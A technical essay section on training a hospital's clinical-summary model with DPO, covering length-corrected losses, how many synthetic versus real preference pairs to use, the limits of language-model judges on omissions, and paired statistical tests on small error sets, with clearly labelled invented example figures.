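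The length term doesn't help if the chosen summary is always four tokens longer, because it adds the same 4α to every margin and the loss still falls as the model favours longer summaries. The correction may also be too weak over several rounds of training. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports that both this loss and a simpler length penalty reduced length only to a limited extent.

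Another common change is to divide each log-probability ratio by the answer's length:

L = −log σ( β × [ r(y⁺)/|y⁺| − r(y⁻)/|y⁻| ] )

The ordinary ratio is a sum over tokens, so the same change per token adds up to more in a longer answer. If every token's log-probability rises by 0.01, the sum rises by 4 for a 400-token answer and by 2 for a 200-token one, but the average rises by 0.01 for both. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of such losses, and *Limite 1B* (2026) uses this one with β = 5.

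That β of 5 is larger than the usual 0.1 because averages are smaller than sums. Dividing 5 by the length of a 50-token answer gives the usual 0.1 per token, but a 400-token summary gets only 0.0125, which ties the model more loosely to its frozen copy. This may explain why averaging sometimes does harm. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that averaging significantly lowered another DPO variant's scores on two chat tests, and notes that it effectively reduces β. Averaging also leaves any link between length and the label in the data. Curci and colleagues used a length-normalised loss throughout, and training on their two-model pairs still produced worse models.

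Both losses deal only with length and would not help with abbreviations or a typical opening phrase. They also don't stop the probabilities of near-identical answers from falling together, so the hospital may still need the extra likelihood term from RISE.

### Where to start with little time

A small team could take the remedies in this order:

1. **Make both answers from one text and edit both.** This needs no second writer and no change to the training, and it balances traces that nobody has noticed.
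2. **Match lengths within pairs.** A script can check this in minutes, and DPO can turn a small difference into much longer answers.
3. **If several models write the answers, balance them within each kind of prompt.** With injected errors, this only requires assigning the writers differently. With judged drafts, the team should first work out how many pairs it will lose and how many labels will be wrong.
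4. **Add a few hundred ties if a trial run shows that the model still relies on a particular feature.** Clinicians have to confirm that the difference is harmless, so it makes sense to wait until the tests have identified one.
5. **Change the loss if new drafts are still too long.** The change takes a few lines of code, but α or β then needs tuning, which uses up scarce real data.
6. **Put both answers through one rewriter if they have to come from different authors.** This comes late because every rewritten summary needs another check for errors.
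7. **Consider RRM or Crome for a separate reward model that ranks drafts.** Both need many extra pairs, and neither has been shown to work with a few hundred originals.

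## Choosing how many pairs to generate and judging the result on little real data

Once the hospital team's synthetic pairs pass the tests for artefacts, the team could generate tens of thousands of them. It has to decide how many are worth training on, how to use its few real pairs, and how to tell from a few dozen real errors whether the model has improved.

### What a fixed budget buys

In November 2026, Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic pairs on the same budget. They trained Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all open models, for helpful conversation and for summarising Reddit posts. The human pairs came from public datasets. For the synthetic pairs, an 8B model wrote the prompts and two answers to each, then Qwen3 32B compared the answers 32 times, and the majority verdict became the label. Each model was trained with SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO on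 the pairs. gpt-oss-20b judged the trained models' answers to 2,048 new prompts. The win rate is the fraction of cases in which it preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

A synthetic pair cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summaries, and nearly all of that went to judging. The team assumed a human pair cost $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid crowdworkers. At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

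Synthetic pairs brought most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending for helpfulness and the first $100 (about 5,000 pairs) for summaries. After that, win rates levelled off or fell. Olmo's helpfulness win rate dropped from 0.876 to 0.794 at the $1,000 level. Banerjee and colleagues think data quality limited the gains, since one generator and one judge produced all the synthetic pairs. Human pairs helped little at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, they beat the best synthetic helpfulness result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summaries, they didn't catch up with synthetic pairs for any model.

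Small human datasets could even do harm. Qwen already wrote fair summaries before any training, and its win rate changed as follows:

| Human pairs | 0 | 76 | 230 | 307 | 769 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a little training damaged an ability Qwen already had. The other two models started near zero, so they had almost no ability to damage. Each run combined SFT with DPO, so it isn't clear which stage caused the drop. Like Qwen, the hospital's model starts with some ability, since it already writes usable drafts, and the team's 300 real pairs are close to the number that gave the worst result in the table.

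Published prices per pair don't transfer well to the hospital. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of a human-annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70, or $1,000 to $7,000 for 10,000 pairs. A clinician who takes 20 minutes per comparison, at a hypothetical wage of $60 an hour, costs $20 per pair. The hospital's synthetic pairs will also cost more than a cent each. If clinicians spend three minutes checking each of 150 pairs from a batch of 3,000, the checks add 15 cents per pair across the batch.

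### What a judge's win rate can miss

The win rates are good evidence that training on easily generated pairs quickly improves the way a model answers in general, but much weaker evidence about its effect on rare errors in specialist work.

One reason is that Banerjee and colleagues told the judge to put format and conciseness first when comparing summaries, so that a short, tidy summary should beat a longer one even if it "covers somewhat less". That is reasonable for Reddit posts, but at the hospital, where omissions are the most common error, the same instructions could lead the judge to favour a model that leaves things out.

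Rare errors also have little effect on an overall win rate. In the invented catalogue, at most 14 of 300 drafts (4.7%) contain a wrong negation. If each of these errors had turned an even contest into a certain loss, training that removed them all would raise the win rate by half of 4.7%, or 2.3 percentage points. With 2,048 comparisons, the 95% interval is about ±2.2 points, so the team could barely detect the change. If the judge detected only a third of the errors, the rise would be 0.8 points. A style change that affects every draft could easily move the win rate by more.

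A rise in a general benchmark score doesn't prove that a model learned the intended distinction between chosen and rejected answers. In an older experiment, Devanathan and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B with DPO and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of general questions on which GPT-4 marks the answers out of 10. The score was 6.75 before DPO and 6.99 after it. When they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in half of the pairs, which leaves no information in the labels, the score was 7.08. These differences are small and may be noise.

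Language-model judges can miss most omissions in medical text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that the best configurations caught only 24.6% to 36.9% of the omissions that researchers had planted in clinical notes. For wrong or invented statements, the same judge scored 0.94 on errors constructed for the test but 0.83 on errors that physicians had curated. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reports that language-model judges generally agreed with specialists on which AI system was best, but not on the order of the rest. The rank correlation with the specialists was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. A judge that can find a clear winner may therefore still be too unreliable to choose between two versions of the hospital's model.

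### Mixing real and synthetic pairs

Banerjee and colleagues also split $13,000 between human and synthetic pairs, spending 95% to 99% of it on human ones. Nearly every mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. For Llama's summaries, mixtures scored 0.52 to 0.56, compared with 0.59 for human pairs alone and 0.72 for synthetic pairs alone.

This result covers only one way of mixing, in which synthetic and human pairs went into the same training run. Synthetic helpfulness pairs were so cheap that 5% of the budget bought about 64,000 of them, alongside 9,500 human pairs. The experiment did not test training on one kind after the other, or adding a few human pairs aimed at particular weaknesses, which Banerjee and colleagues suggest for future work.

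Results from supervised training are more encouraging. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, fine-tuned models to check claims against a text and to answer questions about it. They fixed the number of examples, usually at 5,000, and varied how many were synthetic. Replacing just 125 synthetic examples with human ones reliably improved the results. On one dataset, adding 200 human examples helped as much as adding over 17,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic examples came mainly from GPT-3.5, so newer generators may narrow the gap.

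Real pairs can also correct the labels on synthetic ones. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, change the DPO loss to

L = L(judge's labels, many pairs) − [ L(judge's labels, trusted pairs) − L(trusted labels, trusted pairs) ]

The judge labels the trusted pairs too, and the part in square brackets estimates how far its errors distort the loss. The full method also reweights the trusted pairs to allow for differences between the two sets of answers. In a test on summaries, the trusted labels came from Claude Haiku 5.5, not from people. The judge had a built-in preference for longer texts and agreed with those labels only 63% of the time. With 20% trusted labels, mixing the two kinds of label without correction gave a win rate of 71.8%, and the correction raised it to 74.6%. With 5%, or about 740 prompts, the correction raised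 it from 67.1% to 69.5%, but there was almost no difference according to a second judge.

The hospital could use this correction for sampled drafts that a judge has ranked. Injected errors, whose labels are already known, don't need it.

### Synthetic first, real last

A team can also train on synthetic data first and finish with real data. In the Ukrainian grammar experiments by Luhtaru and colleagues, this order worked slightly better than human data alone. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) offers an explanation for a much simpler kind of model: good synthetic data give training on real data a better starting point, which matters most when real data are limited. In video recognition, *Curriculum-Based Strategies for Efficient Cross-Domain Action Recognition* (2026) reports that fine-tuning in two steps worked as well as merging the datasets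 or slightly better.

None of these results comes from DPO, in which a later training stage can weaken what the model learned in an earlier one. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) describes models trained first to be helpful and then to be harmless. After the second stage, the margin had increased on only 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs. The hospital's real pairs contain few wrong negations, so a final stage on real pairs alone could weaken what the model had learned from generated ones. Dropping real data is also risky. *SAIL* (2026) links a sharp second-round fall in image generators' performance to training without human preference pairs.

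A sensible compromise is to train on generated pairs first, then on the real pairs together with some generated pairs of the rarer types. The team can reuse the equal-style versions of the real pairs that it made for the artefact tests, so that training doesn't end on the clinicians' style.

### Overfitting on few pairs

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, ran over 1,000 fine-tuning experiments to find how best to split a budget between SFT examples and preference pairs. With fewer than 1,000 examples in total, SFT alone did best. As the total grew beyond that, so did the best share of preference pairs. They tested summaries, helpfulness, following exact instructions and school mathematics, but did not check for the unsupported facts that SFT on clinicians' edits can teach. The hospital should therefore include a model trained only with SFT in its comparisons,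 and count that model's errors by type.

Making many pairs from few prompts is a poor substitute for using more prompts. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to write sonnets. DPO on 65 pairs from new prompts raised its score from about 41.5 to 41.7, but with 325 pairs from 65 prompts, training became unstable and brought no gain. Banerjee and colleagues used each post for a single pair because reusing posts had made their data less diverse. If the hospital makes 6,000 pairs from 300 summaries, it will have 20 pairs per patient, and notes from new patients would probably help more than further edits to the same texts.

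Overfitting may not show in the training records. When Devanathan and colleagues trained on human preferences with the default β of 0.1, the training loss fell from 0.283 to 0.031 between the first quarter of training and the end, but the MT-Bench score rose only from 6.64 to 6.72. After they reduced β to 0.00625, the score reached 7.18. IPO, an alternative to DPO designed to resist overfitting, did slightly worse even with a tuned β, and *POPri* (2025) also reports that switching to IPO didn't solve the problem.

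The loss on held-out pairs is also a poor guide. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) shows a run in which the model version with the lowest held-out loss did not have the best win rate. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO settings and finds that the log-probability ratio of the chosen answers was more useful for selecting a version than margin or reward accuracy.

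### Training on doubling amounts

No formula gives the right number of pairs. The hospital can find a reasonable number by experiment:

1. Run SFT, then start DPO from the same model each time, on 375, 750, 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000 generated pairs. Each set contains the smaller ones and has the same mix of error types.
2. As in the trial runs for artefacts, leave out a quarter of the patients at every stage of training, and repeat until each quarter has been left out once.
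3. Have each model write new drafts for the patients it hasn't seen, and count how many of the known errors in their old drafts occur again.
4. Stop when two doublings in a row bring no clear fall in these errors, and keep the smallest amount that did about as well as the best.

Here are some invented results:

| Generated pairs | Omissions (80 cases) | Wrong numbers (40 cases) | Wrong negations (14 cases) |
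|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 7 |
| 375 | 37 | 15 | 7 |
| 750 | 32 | 11 | 7 |
| 1,500 | 28 | 9 | 6 |
| 3,000 | 28 | 9 | 7 |
| 6,000 | 30 | 9 | 7 |

The team stops at 1,500 pairs. More pairs from the same generator don't help with omissions or wrong numbers, and no amount helps with wrong negations. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a similar result on a far larger scale, where adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a reward model's training data brought almost no gain.

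Clinicians' time is now better spent on negations, the generator's weak point. They can compare the generated negations with the 14 real ones and write new pairs by hand if the generator can't imitate the real ones. *RLTHF* (2025) similarly directs human annotators to the pairs where a model's labels are least accurate.

The rest of their time should go into test cases. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) describes a project that trained on machine-made pairs and kept all 414 pairs based on human judgments for testing. The hospital has 100 test records, which would contain about 27 omissions at the catalogue's rate. If clinicians correct 50 more drafts, the team will have about 40 omissions and 100 errors in all. It should use these records only once, after choosing the amount of data and all the settings. If it picked the best of many runs by test score,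 that score would be partly luck.

### A fall from 50% to 35% in 40 cases

Each test case is a set of notes for which the old model (after SFT but before DPO) once made a known error. Its output is partly random, so it may not repeat that error in a new draft, and both models therefore have to write new drafts. Suppose the old model again leaves out the important fact in 20 of 40 cases (50%), and the new model leaves it out in 14 (35%). Comparing the new model's drafts with the original ones, all of which had the omission, would wrongly suggest a fall from 100% to 35%.

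If the team treats the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 40 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 40) = 0.109

The 95% interval extends 1.96 times this on either side, giving a fall of 15 ± 21 percentage points. The true change could be anything from a fall of 36 points to a rise of 6.

But both models worked on the same 40 cases, so the team can compare them case by case:

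| | New model includes the fact | New model omits it |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model includes the fact** | 18 | 2 |
| **Old model omits it** | 8 | 12 |

Only the 10 cases in which the models differ contribute to the change. With b = 8 cases fixed, c = 2 newly wrong and n = 40 cases in total, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(10 − 0.9) / 40 = 0.075

The interval shrinks to 15 ± 14.8 points. To narrow it to ±10 points, the team would need about 180 cases if it treated the results as independent, but about 90 with a paired comparison.

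An interval that only just excludes zero deserves suspicion when there are so few cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formulas, which assume a bell curve, give intervals that are too narrow for small tests. They also fail when every case has the same result. If the new model makes no errors in seven cases, they give an error rate of 0% ± 0, while the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to 35%.

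*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Bonett–Price interval for paired yes-or-no results with 15 to 100 cases. This method adds one imaginary case each to b and c, and so two to n, before applying the formula. For the hospital, the interval runs from a 1-point rise to a 30-point fall. The matching significance test, McNemar's test with a mid-p correction, gives p = 0.065. The new model probably omits less, but 40 cases are too few to be sure.

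### Pooling cases without hiding a dangerous type

Combining all 100 errors gives a more precise answer. These figures are also invented:

| Error type | Cases | Old model | New model | Fixed | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 40 | 20 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong number | 20 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong timing | 15 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Unsupported addition | 15 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong negation | 7 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
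| Other | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 38 | 19 | 7 |

Errors fell by 12 points overall, with a Bonett–Price interval of about 2 to 22 points. The interval is a little too narrow because some of the errors come from the same patient, but the team still has reasonable evidence that the new model repeats fewer errors.

Wrong negations rose from 3 to 5, which the total doesn't show. Two extra errors in seven cases could easily be chance, but a missed allergy is dangerous, so the team should collect more negation cases before releasing the model rather than rely on the total. Reports should always give results by type, with the number of cases beside each percentage.

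Generating several new drafts per case also helps if a model makes an error on only some attempts, but not if it always makes the same error with the same notes. Extra drafts also can't replace additional patients.

### Using a judge to stretch the clinicians' labels

A judge can read thousands of drafts, but Arawjo warns against running statistics on its raw verdicts. In one simulated example, a judge that favours long texts scored two writing styles. The judge's scores showed no difference between the styles, although they agreed closely with human scores. After a correction based on 15 human-scored texts per style, the plainer and shorter style led by 1.4 points out of 25.

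In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected error rate = judge's rate on all drafts + (clinicians' rate − judge's rate) on the labelled drafts

The labelled drafts must be a random sample, and nobody may use them to improve the judge's instructions. Arawjo advises at least 30 labels per model and gives a formula for how many labels the result is worth:

effective labels = m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

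Here m is the number of labelled drafts, N is the number of drafts the judge has read, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the clinicians'. With 40 labels, 1,000 drafts and ρ² = 0.4, the result is as precise as one from 65 labels alone. Arawjo considers a judge too poor to be worth using if ρ² is below about 0.2.

A judge that checks for omissions may fall below that limit. If about 27% of drafts contain an omission, and the judge detects them at the rates given in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, with false alarms on 2.7% to 6.2% of sound notes, ρ² is only about 0.12 to 0.15. Adding the judge's scores to the 40 labels would then be about as informative as having 47 labels without the judge. For omissions, the hospital might as well rely on its clinicians. A judge, or a simple program, is more likely to help with wrong numbers.

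### Checking for new errors and lost abilities

Test cases built from old errors can't reveal new kinds of error. Clinicians should also read a random sample of complete drafts from both models, without knowing which model wrote each one, and record every error they find.

The team also needs to check abilities that the pairs didn't target. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* reports results for 16 settings. One improved an agent's performance on airline, retail and banking tasks, another reduced its banking score to 0.01, and a third made it lose much of its ability on airline and retail tasks. An average over all the tasks could have hidden some of this damage.

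For the hospital, the checks should include drafts from every ward, any other documents the model writes, and a few hundred general tasks that a program can score. The team should decide beforehand how large a decline it would accept, then check whether the confidence interval rules out a larger one. Finding no significant decline in 30 tasks is very weak evidence that the model hasn't got worse.

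Counting the answers that stop before the end of a sentence is a very easy check. Banerjee and colleagues found that the share of such answers rose from 5.5% to 17.5% when Olmo's helpfulness win rate dropped at the $1,000 level. A sudden rise is a reason to run the full tests, but a steady rate doesn't show that the model is sound.
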